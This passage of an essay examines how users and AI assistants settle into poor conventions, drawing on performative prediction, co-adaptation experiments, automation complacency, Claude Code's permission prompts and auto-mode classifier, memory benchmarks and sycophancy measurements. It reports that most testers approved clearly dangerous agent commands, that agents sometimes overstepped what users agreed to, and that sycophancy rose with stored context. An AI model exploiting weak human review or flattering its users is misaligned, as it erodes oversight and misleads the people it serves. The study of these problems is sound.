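The people in these experiments did best with a machine that followed them quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a related result for a person and an assistant. In their model, the person knows what she wants in each round, the assistant sees only her actions, and both receive the same reward. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and split the shortfall into two main parts. The first is how far a single planner would fall short while learning to choose for both. The second is the reward the pair loses while the assistant catches up after each change in the person's way of working.

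So the pair does well if the person rarely changes course and the assistant adapts fast. With suitable algorithms for both and enough rounds, the average reward per round reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

However, the proof requires the person to follow an algorithm that works out what a planner in charge of both sides would choose, and to carry out her half of that plan even while the assistant is still responding badly. An analyst following this algorithm would keep writing full briefs until the assistant learned to handle them, but she can't do so if she has never considered writing full briefs. The proof also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, while a real assistant often gets no feedback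 on whether the report was good.

### Retraining on behaviour the model has shaped

Developers often update assistants in batches. They collect data on how people use the current version, train a new version on that data, release it and collect data again. But people's behaviour depends on the version they were using. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this problem. A prediction is "performative" if making it changes the thing it predicts.

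Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that people produce when the developer deploys θ, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss on a piece of data *z*. Each round of retraining picks the settings with the lowest average loss on data from the last version:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θₖ)

A model is performatively *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is performatively *optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. A stable model is the best one for the behaviour it has caused, but another model might cause better behaviour.

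Suppose θ is how many minutes of explanation the assistant expects from a user for each task, and *z* is how many she gives. Users give more when the assistant expects more, so that *z* averages 1 + 0.5θ. The loss is ½(θ − *z*)² + 0.2*z*, which counts both the mismatch and the user's effort. (Individual users vary around the average, but if the variance is constant it adds the same amount to every loss, and we can ignore it.)

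Retraining treats *z* as given, so it sets θ to the latest average. Starting from 0, θ goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2. Users then give 2 minutes, there is no mismatch, and the loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. But the loss that a given θ really leads to is

½(θ − 1 − 0.5θ)² + 0.2(1 + 0.5θ) = ½(0.5θ − 1)² + 0.2 + 0.1θ,

which is lowest at θ = 1.6. Users then give 1.8 minutes, and the loss is ½(0.2)² + 0.36 = 0.38. By expecting slightly less than it gets, the assistant saves its users some effort. Retraining can't find this, because in the data from θ = 2 every other setting looks worse.

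The difference here is small, and Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which stable and optimal models are always close. The difference grows if users' effort counts for more. If each minute of effort added 1 to the loss instead of 0.2, retraining would still settle at θ = 2, because the weight on effort doesn't affect where it ends up. The loss there would be 2, compared with 1.5 at θ = 0.

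*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, states that retraining converges to a single stable point when ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly people's behaviour responds to the model, γ how sharply the loss curves as the settings change, and β how much the slope of the loss depends on the data. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 1, so every starting point leads to 2. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) relies on a similar condition for convergence to a unique stable point when several models retrain at once and affect each other's data.

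When people respond more strongly, the starting point can matter. Suppose users give 1 minute of explanation if the assistant expects less than 2, and 3 minutes if it expects 2 or more. Retraining that starts below 2 settles at 1, with a loss of 0.2. If it starts at 2 or above, it settles at 3, with a loss of 0.6. A developer whose early users were unusually thorough could therefore end up with an assistant that requires three times as much explanation as necessary. When the response is strong, a single stable model may also not exist, or may be computationally hard to find, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

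### When both sides keep changing

Many learning methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is correct only if the partner isn't learning too. When both are learning in a game with several possible conventions, they may never settle on one.

Biswas and colleagues tested this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players have to make one of three salads without discussing which. Each player can reach only some of the ingredients, so both have to pick the same recipe. Agents trained by standard methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners that never changed their approach, but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners that adapted. An earlier version of the work, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), reports that such agents kept switching between recipes,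 and that five times as many episodes per round helped them little.

Agents that learned together in pairs succeeded every time with their training partner, but less than 19% of the time with other partners. Some new pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad, which suggests that each agent had developed private signals with its training partner.

NestRL trains agents in layers. It starts with simple hand-written agents, each committed to one recipe. It trains a second layer of agents to adapt to these, then freezes the second layer and trains the final agent to work with it. The final agent therefore practises with partners who adapt to it, but it can't develop private signals with them because they are no longer being trained. The final agent succeeded 82% of the time with new adaptive partners. The layered training also raised the success rate of all five rival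 designs, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the training rather than the agent's design.

The layers learned complementary roles. The second layer learned to wait to see what its partner was making, while the final agent learned to commit first. The final agent led in about 80% of episodes, and its partner followed in 84% of those. In a study with 25 people, pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with the NestRL agent and in 52.0% with the strongest competing agent. People also rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive.

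This is good evidence that an agent can help a pair settle on a convention. But any of the three salads counted as a success, so the tests don't show whether it would help a pair settle on the better of two conventions. An agent that commits early and gets people to follow could also establish a poor convention efficiently.

### Testing whether history matters

In experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, people and machines adapted to each other and often ended up somewhere worse than they could have. These results don't show lock-in, because the machine's learning rule selected the outcome. The outcome changed when the researchers changed the rule, but not when they kept the rule and changed the starting point. They repeated the experiment in which the machine steered people to its own optimum, starting it from *m* = 0 instead of *m* = *h*, and play ended up at the same optimum. This is expected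 mathematically, because the multiple of *h* that the machine uses has only one stable resting point, 5/11, which lies between the two starting values, 0 and 1.

The design also removed much of the history that might have mattered. The researchers started the cursor at a random position in each trial, and in the speed experiment they randomly swapped left and right so that people couldn't memorise where the equilibria were. This made sense for their purposes, but it prevented people from forming the habits that are relevant to studying lock-in.

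Settling quickly is not evidence of lock-in either. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task with a robot that estimated how much each of them cared about staying on target. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and fell rapidly when the instructions told them to go passive, whichever phase came first. The pair's behaviour was stable only as long as the person kept it up.

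History can affect where two agents settle only if the same rule allows more than one stable outcome. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number. The best equilibrium is for both to choose 0, but there are many others in which the numbers cancel out, such as 4 and −4. If one agent starts at 4 and they take turns making their best reply, they settle at 4 and −4. The paper also shows that agents can't get stuck this way in its games if the shared benefit is smooth, because best replies then lead to the best equilibrium. The choice between a short instruction and a full brief is not smooth in this sense, since a partial brief may be no more useful than no brief.

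For the same reason, we should read guarantees of convergence with some care. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) prove that a helper can learn optimal behaviour from a person's actions, without seeing her goal or how well she is doing, and they support this with experiments on people. But one of their assumptions, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out goals where improvement can stop short of the best outcome, which is the trap the analyst is in.

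An experiment on path dependence would have to vary the early history while holding the game and the learning rule fixed. The briefing game would work because it has two stable conventions, one clearly better than the other. For the first twenty sessions, the assistant could work in small steps with half the participants and do whole tasks with the other half. Researchers would then switch every assistant to the same learning rule. The two groups should converge on the same convention if the rule determines the outcome, and keep different ones if history does. Researchers would have to assign the histories at random, because pairs that settle into small steps by themselves may just like working that way. The study would also need to run long enough to distinguish a pair that is stuck from one that is learning slowly.

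It would also help to give some people a new assistant with no record of them after the early sessions, and to have some assistants keep their record but work with a new person. If the small steps continue with a new assistant, the person's expectations are probably maintaining them. If they continue when the person changes instead, the cause is more likely to be the assistant's record, which in a deployed product would be its stored memory.

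Finally, the researchers could pair each history with both a slow-adapting and a fast-adapting assistant. In the briefing game, an assistant that gave equal weight to all twenty past sessions needed sixteen full briefs before it changed, while an assistant that responded only to the latest message would change after one. If people given a fast assistant reached the good convention whatever their history, a designer could deal with the assistant's side of the problem by making it adapt faster. If they still didn't try a full brief, the designer would have to change what users expect.

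## What holds the user in place: habit and automation complacency

An assistant's ability to adapt quickly doesn't help an analyst who never sends it a full brief. She doesn't send one partly because she expects it to be wasted. But people also keep using inferior methods when they have no such doubts, because the familiar method is easier at every step. Once a routine usually works, they check it less, so they may not notice what they lose by using it. Psychologists have studied both problems, mostly with ordinary software and flight simulators. The closest evidence from a deployed AI system comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

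### Cheap steps and costly methods

In 1987 John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described the "paradox of the active user". Software users want to get on with their work, so they don't stop to learn the methods that would let them finish it sooner. They also use what they already know to make sense of a new program, which helps them get started but can leave them using it like their old one. Either tendency makes sense when they are busy, but it can last for years.

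Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray named the result "stable suboptimal performance" in 2004. One of the people they studied was an expert architect who had moved from paper to a computer-aided design program but kept the sequence of steps that paper drafting had required. Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues recount the case in *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*. The architect knew the job extremely well, so inexperience can't be the explanation.

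Fu and Gray argue that people usually choose one action at a time rather than a whole method. They favour actions that need little thought and immediately change something on the screen, because the change helps them see what to do next. A method built from such actions can take longer than one that begins with planning, even though each action was the easiest available at the time.

Suppose each of the analyst's thirty exchanges takes a minute, while a full brief would take ten minutes to write and the resulting draft another five to correct. The brief would halve her total time, but her immediate choice is between one minute of work that gets the March figures loaded and ten minutes that leave her with only a long message. If she thinks of writing a brief halfway through, switching would no longer save time, because finishing in small steps and starting again with a brief would each take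 another fifteen minutes.

Practice strengthens the preference. As Gray and colleagues explain, a method gets faster with use, so a practised method can outperform a better one that the person has only just learned. This temporary loss from switching, called the performance dip, matters when deciding whether a change is worthwhile. The same thing happens to people who learn to use a program's menus before learning to write scripts, which are faster. Their case is quite close to the analyst's, since a script, like a brief, sets out the whole job before any of it is done.

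However, a method that could be faster is not always worth replacing. Gray and colleagues quote the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who noted in 1913 that a person who stays at one level of skill may have more important things to do, or may find that the improvement wouldn't be worth the time. Such a user's method is inefficient, but it isn't a poor convention, because by her own standards she is no worse off for keeping it.

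### Why feedback and training may not be enough

Showing people what they lose by using their method, and letting them draw their own conclusions, may not be enough to make them change it. Neth, Sims and Gray tested a version of this approach in *Melioration Despite More Information* (2005) and were surprised that it failed.

In the experiment, 22 students pressed one of two buttons 500 times. Each press paid either three cents or nothing. *m* is the share of the last ten presses that went to the better button.

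- The better button paid with probability (2/3)*m*.
- The tempting button paid with probability 1/3 + (2/3)*m*.

The tempting button's chance of paying on the next press was therefore always higher by 1/3, which is worth one cent. But choosing it instead of the better button lowered *m* by a tenth for the next ten presses, which reduced the chance of payment on each by 1/15 and lost two cents in total. Somebody who always pressed the better button could expect to earn $10, compared with $5 for somebody who always pressed the tempting one. Psychologists call a preference for the immediate gain in this kind of situation "melioration".

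A screen compared what the student had earned with what the best strategy would have earned, every 10 presses for one group and every 100 for the other. Nineteen of the 22 students still clearly favoured the tempting button. The group with more frequent feedback earned $6.77 on average and the other group $6.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have done better choosing by coin toss, which has an expected payoff of $7.50. Both groups also chose the better button less often in the last hundred presses than in the first hundred.

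Part of the trouble may be that frequent feedback discourages a sincere attempt to change. If a student who has pressed only the tempting button switches completely to the better one, her first ten presses earn nine cents on average under the payment rule. Staying put would have earned ten, and the screen shows that she could have had twenty. She doesn't earn twenty cents until the next ten presses. Feedback every hundred presses avoids this problem, since a complete switch would earn about $1.89 instead of $1.00, but she would have to keep going for a hundred presses to see it. An assistant that scores each session separately could discourage the analyst in the same way if her first few briefs are clumsy.

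The task was artificial, with random rewards and a rule that nobody explained. Neth and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Richard Tunney and David Shanks in which people found the better option when the size of the reward varied instead of its probability. The preference for the immediate gain was also weaker when people had a period of exploration first. The students in the 2005 experiment were very curious afterwards about the best strategy, so they probably lacked knowledge more than motivation. An assistant can provide such knowledge by telling its user that it handles full briefs.

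Typists are a harder case because they do know about the better method. In a 2003 study, Eldad Yechiam and colleagues gave people extensive training in touch typing. Once the training ended and the typists' main aim was to produce documents, they tended to go back to looking at the keys. Gray and colleagues attribute this mainly to the effort of switching and the drop in performance while switching. If the analyst is like these typists, a good tutorial on writing briefs might change what she does in a quiet week but not on the day the report is due.

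### When people stop checking

Habit affects how the user does her own part of the work, while automation complacency affects how she checks the assistant's part. Complacency can keep a poor convention going because the user misses the evidence against it. If the assistant occasionally loads the wrong month and the analyst no longer checks, her routine is worse by her own standards than she thinks, and she sees no reason to change it.

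*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence, from two experiments with 40 people in all. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment in detail. In the main experiment, 24 people ran a simulated cockpit on a computer. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick and keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. When the system missed one, the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice and press a key.

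Every ten-minute block had sixteen faults. In the constant condition, the system caught fourteen (87.5%) in every block for half the people and nine (56.25%) for the rest. In the variable condition, it alternated between the two levels.

The two conditions started about equal. From the second block onwards, people with the variable system noticed significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block, they were noticing over 80%, while people with the constant system stayed at a low level. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off. People who had used the constant system then improved, but they never caught up.

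Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from an idea of the psychologist Ellen Langer, "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when she first meets it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. This is path dependence within one person's head. It also means that the consistency which makes an assistant pleasant to use may be what stops people from checking it. (Nobody would make an assistant unreliable on purpose to keep its users alert, but a designer can vary other things, such as when help arrives, as a later section discusses.)

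Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant system caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults. People who needed to step in seven times in ten minutes missed about the same high percentage of those faults as people who needed to step in twice. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But if people had divided their attention according to need, those with the worse system should have watched it more closely.

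When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. So complacency in this setting depended on having other tasks to do. Users of AI assistants nearly always have other tasks, and often use an assistant for that reason.

One remedy is to return the task to the user for a while. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, participants used the same kind of simulator for three half-hour sessions. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, some participants took manual control of the gauges for ten minutes. In one group everyone did this, and in another only those who had monitored poorly did. Once the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more failures than before.

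Such a handover may also cause little disruption. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between manual and automated control in ten-minute blocks, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when a task came back to them. The analyst could similarly check the figures herself for one report in every few. We don't know how long the benefit would last for a task she does once a month instead of continuously.

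### Approving commands in Claude Code

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and for a long time it asked for permission before each such action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users were accepting 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

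A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. The rise from 93% doesn't prove it either, because newer models may propose fewer bad commands. To detect complacency, we need to know how often people approve dangerous commands.

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

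Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the flight simulator result, where people monitored poorly after spending time with a system that behaved consistently. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would exaggerate the decline.

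Even before testers had seen many prompts, about 83% of them approved a clearly dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't be the main cause. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving everything from their ordinary work. Others may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. If so, careful programmers would catch more dangerous commands when their own files were at risk. The study shows that a permission prompt can be very weak protection, but 13.6% is probably not a good estimate of how often real users catch a dangerous command.

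### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, itself a language model, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks the product returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, except for users who had already set a different default. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

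The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the testers' study (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. We can calculate from these figures that 110 commands got past both, and that having a person review every command as these testers did would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the product, and an agent that stops less often can do more paid work. The announcement also reports that auto mode users on Anthropic's business plans submit about 25% more code changes. That figure is partly a sales argument, and teams that adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive.

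Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These figures come from real use, so they are a better guide to practice than a test with nothing at stake. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been working on different things, and the flagging may not have worked equally well for both.

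Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, mostly because it overestimated what the user had agreed to. Anthropic called that version a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed each action. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

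The new default removes a routine that was protecting few people, but it doesn't make anyone more attentive. If the flight simulator results carry over, users will watch a steady and mostly reliable classifier even less than they watched the agent. They may pay more attention to the questions that still reach them, since those are rarer and more likely to matter. Neth and colleagues warned as early as 2005 that people could become too dependent on adaptive interfaces and never acquire the skills to do the task themselves.

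### Complacency or a better use of attention

Claude Code's users don't seem to be inattentive in general. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action, so the people who click through commands evidently read some of what the agent sends them.

A user with limited time ought to be selective. Let *p* be the chance that a prompt contains something bad, *d* the chance that she would spot it if she read the prompt, *L* the time she would lose if it went through, and *c* the time it takes to read. Reading is worthwhile when

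*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose she takes ten seconds to read a command, reading catches half of the bad ones, and each bad one she approves wastes an eight-hour day, or 28,800 seconds. If fewer than about one command in 1,440 is bad, she saves time on average by approving everything without reading it. She disagrees with two in five plans, so those are worth reading even when a mistake would waste only a minute or two.

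The case for concentrating on plans assumes an average loss, but a single command can destroy far more than a day's work. If the worst-case loss were a hundred times as large, reading commands would be worth the time even if only one in 144,000 was bad. No individual user sees enough commands to estimate a rate that low. She will see a long run of harmless ones, and the longer it lasts, the safer it will seem to stop reading.

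The evidence on how supervision changes with experience is also mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its agents. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full auto-approval, rising to over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Complacency alone would predict more auto-approval and fewer interruptions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets both increases together as a sign that people learn when to step in.

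That may be right, but there are less flattering explanations for the interruptions. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore be objections that users would once have made by refusing an action. Experienced users also set more ambitious tasks, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, and longer tasks give them more time to interrupt. The article's summary is that experienced users don't step in much more often. The experienced group also presumably excludes people who found the agent too unreliable, since they would have given up well before their 750th session.

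Auto-approval is also ambiguous. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default. Some people may have wanted the agent to be more independent from the start but taken a while to change the setting. For them, approving every action in the early sessions was the poor convention, and switching to auto-approval ended it.

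Many users seem to have automated more approvals than a careful division of attention would justify. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had at least one rule so broad that it allowed almost anything. A narrow rule for a harmless, frequent command makes sense because it frees the user to check other commands. A rule that covers everything lets risky commands run as freely as routine ones. It also stays in force, so one lapse in attention can leave the user unprotected for months.

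The most likely explanation is that people divide their attention sensibly between kinds of prompt but badly within each kind. They have learned that plans deserve more attention than commands, but they don't pick out the rare command that deserves it too. The testers' study suggests they may miss that command even when its text makes the danger plain. This fits the flight simulator results, where people detected failures well when they had no other task but didn't watch more closely when the system was worse.

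### Traces in interaction logs

Habit and complacency call for different remedies, so it would help a designer to distinguish them using ordinary usage records. The table lists patterns we would expect from the experiments above. These are predictions to check against a particular product's data, and one user can show more than one pattern.

| What to look at | Habit | Complacency | Well-placed attention |
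|---|---|---|---|
| Time before approving | No particular pattern | Short, whatever the prompt contains | Longer for unusual or risky actions |
| Refusals and corrections | Frequent, but always within the same small steps | Rarer as prompts accumulate | Concentrated where errors are likely |
| When errors come to light | During the work | Later, through repairs and repeated tasks | Mostly during the work |
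| After the assistant improves | Same kind of request as before | Same or less checking | Checking rises at first, then falls |
| After training or a reminder | A new method for a while, then relapse | More checking for a while | Little change |

The analyst could easily act from habit without being complacent. She might correct every chart the assistant draws and still ask for each one separately. Another user might write excellent full briefs but send the finished report to the board without reading it. Counting messages per task, for example, would identify the first user but not the second, and the approval rate would not reliably identify either.

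A designer has to look at users one at a time to find habits. Gray and colleagues had nine people play the difficult video game *Space Fortress* for 31 hours each. The average score rose smoothly, but each player's score had flat stretches, sudden drops and sudden leaps. Sometimes a player's score dropped while they were inventing a new method. Average performance across thousands of an assistant's users could likewise improve steadily while many of them were stuck for months.

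A person whose performance has stopped improving may be at a plateau, which a better method would overcome, or at an asymptote, which is as far as the person and the tools can go. Gray and colleagues draw this distinction, but it is often clear only in hindsight which of the two applies. High jumpers in the 1960s seemed close to the human limit until Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards in 1968. An assistant's designer can check more easily by comparing the person with other users who have similar tasks, since they may already be using a better method.

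Drops in performance are easier to interpret if the log contains several measures. When all of a *Space Fortress* player's measures fell together, Gray and colleagues judged that the player was probably distracted or asleep. When some rose while others fell, the player might be trying something new. One player began destroying the fortress so fast that the mines never appeared, lost the points for shooting them, and gave up the method. A similar month in the analyst's log would show a much longer first message than usual, fewer exchanges and more corrections. If she goes back to short instructions the next month, she has tried the better method and given it up, so she needs different help from someone who has never tried it.

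The most informative measure of complacency is how much a user's checking varies with the action being checked. A designer could grade past actions by risk and see whether the user took longer over the risky ones or refused them more often. An expert can recognise a harmless command at a glance, so fast approvals become suspicious only when risky commands get them too, such as when the user approves deleting a folder as fast as listing its contents. Even then, she may have a backup or be reading the changes in another window, which the log would not show.

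Errors that surface late are useful for the same reason. If a user often undoes an action a day after approving it, or comes back to ask for a corrected version of last month's report, she cares about the errors but isn't catching them at the time. Complaints in the same session suggest that she is catching them. Errors that nobody notices lead to neither late corrections nor complaints, so the most complacent users will always look like the most satisfied ones in a log.

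## How memory and personalisation hold the assistant in place

An assistant that learns from a user's behaviour can mistake her silence for satisfaction. If it stores that mistake as a fact about her, it will act on it in later conversations, and its actions will then shape the behaviour it learns from.

### The inference-and-confirmation loop

The analyst's assistant has a note that she likes to approve each step. It could have got there like this:

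1. In her first month, the analyst answers every question the assistant asks. The assistant infers that she likes to approve each step.
2. It stores this as a note.
3. In later sessions it reads the note and works in small steps.
4. She adjusts by sending one short instruction at a time, since longer ones are wasted. The assistant takes her short instructions as more evidence for the note.

The error is in the first step. She would have answered the questions whether or not she liked being asked, because the report was due and the assistant wouldn't continue without her. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deal with the same ambiguity in *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of personalised assistants that draws on anonymised records of social media use. Someone who scrolls past a post may dislike it, or may just be busy. So they never infer a preference from a single skipped post, and they accept a long-term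 preference only after about 20 explicit actions, such as likes, or 100 implicit ones, such as lingering on a post.

Repetition is a good safeguard against a one-off misreading, but it doesn't help much when the assistant is causing the repetition. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds on whether the analyst likes small steps, and assumes that a user who disliked them would complain in half of all sessions. Each session without a complaint then doubles the odds that she likes them. After five sessions the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. But if she wouldn't complain either way, those sessions are no evidence, and the probability should still be 50%.

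An assistant that follows the note doesn't attempt whole reports, so the analyst may never see it write one. She has nothing to compare her thirty exchanges with, and she may not know the note exists. The assistant has no record of how she reacts to a complete draft. Like a performatively stable model, the note fits the behaviour it has helped to cause.

More stored examples can also make a wrong belief harder to correct. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent that had come to associate the word "younger" with addition, and got a problem wrong that contained the word but required subtraction. It also reports that errors of this kind became more common as agents retrieved more examples from memory.

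We don't know how often the whole loop runs in deployed assistants. Most of the evidence covers one step at a time, and much of it comes from simulated users.

### When a stored belief goes out of date

A note can also be right when the assistant writes it and become wrong later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice. In one example, a user says that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning his commute should realise that he has.

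The test, published in May 2026, has 400 such scenarios. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the leg and the commute. Chao and colleagues place the two conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens and ask the model three kinds of question. The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, scored 55.2% overall.

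| Kind of question | Example | Gemini-3.1-pro, same fact | Gemini-3.1-pro, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Built on the old belief | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

Other models did much worse, with GPT-5.4 at 15.7%. The middle row is the most worrying for conventions, because a user who has adapted to an assistant will word her requests to suit its old way of working. Even a model that answers correctly when asked directly will mostly go along with such a request.

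Even when an assistant retrieves the new information, it often still answers wrongly. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that stores notes outside the model and retrieves those that seem relevant. For ordinary requests, LightMem retrieved the new information 67.8% of the time, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. For questions that assumed the old belief, 99% of the answers were wrong even when LightMem had retrieved the new information.

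The problem arose when LightMem stored the new information. It found the old note among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, and the model had to choose between them while also answering the question. This suggests that if an analyst mentions in passing that she now trusts the assistant with whole reports, it may store her remark and still work in small steps.

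The scores may make models look somewhat worse than they are. In one scenario, a user who had got used to life in Portland mentions dry heat and a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives there. A careful assistant might prefer to ask instead. But the test doesn't penalise a system for discarding good memories along with bad ones, because every scenario contains an outdated belief.

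### Outdated preferences in recommendations

*Memora*, a benchmark from April 2026, checks for both mistakes. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated conversations between assistants and ten invented users over periods from a week to three months. The users' preferences, activities and goals changed along the way. The score for an answer is

max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*))

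where *P* is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and *λ* is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. Suppose a question has three current facts to include and one outdated fact to avoid. An answer that uses all four scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75, whereas a test that looked only for the current facts would give it full marks.

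Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations from the memory system that did best at recommending. Outdated memory caused 16 of them, and another 7 came from retrieving only some of the user's preferences. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. With only 25 errors, the true share due to outdated memory could be anywhere from a little under half to four fifths. When the task was to recall or combine facts, most errors came from missing information rather than outdated memory.

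Memory systems relied more on obsolete information as histories grew longer. On a scale of 300 points, their average penalty for using it rose from 18.2 after a week to 29.5 after three months. The penalty for models without a memory system fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but only because the old conversations no longer fitted in their context windows. By default, a memory system meant to preserve what matters about a user will also preserve her old habits.

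### Whether newer models do better

Newer systems score higher on STALE. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) reports about 73% accuracy across all 400 scenarios for a system built on GPT-5.5, with an added step that checks for stored facts that new information may have undermined. Without that step, accuracy was still about 68%, so most of the gain over GPT-5.4's 15.7% seems to come from the newer model or other parts of the system.

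The improvement is uneven across models. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, adapted the harder half of STALE to a team of agents in which one member leaves and returns after things have changed. With a static memory, Gemini-3-flash scored 70% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 22%. TRACE, which checks what a returning agent may still rely on, raised these scores to 89% and 54%. It gave no consistent benefit on their version of Memora, where the changes were explicit. There it scored between 40% and 43% with three recent models, and a rival method scored slightly higher with each. These results can't be compared directly with the April ones because the set-up changed, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away.

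The August 2026 test by Jiang and colleagues includes questions asked after a preference has changed or a temporary interest has ended. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on these when it could read the user's whole history, 79.7% with a written summary that it kept updating, and 56.9% with the memory product Mem0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.7%. These figures suggest that the design of the memory can matter as much as the choice of model. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what the best assistants can now do.

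### More context, more agreement

Memory can also change how readily an assistant agrees with its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

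Each model answered under four conditions: no context, a student's conversations, a memory profile made from those conversations, and synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
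|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | not significant | not significant |
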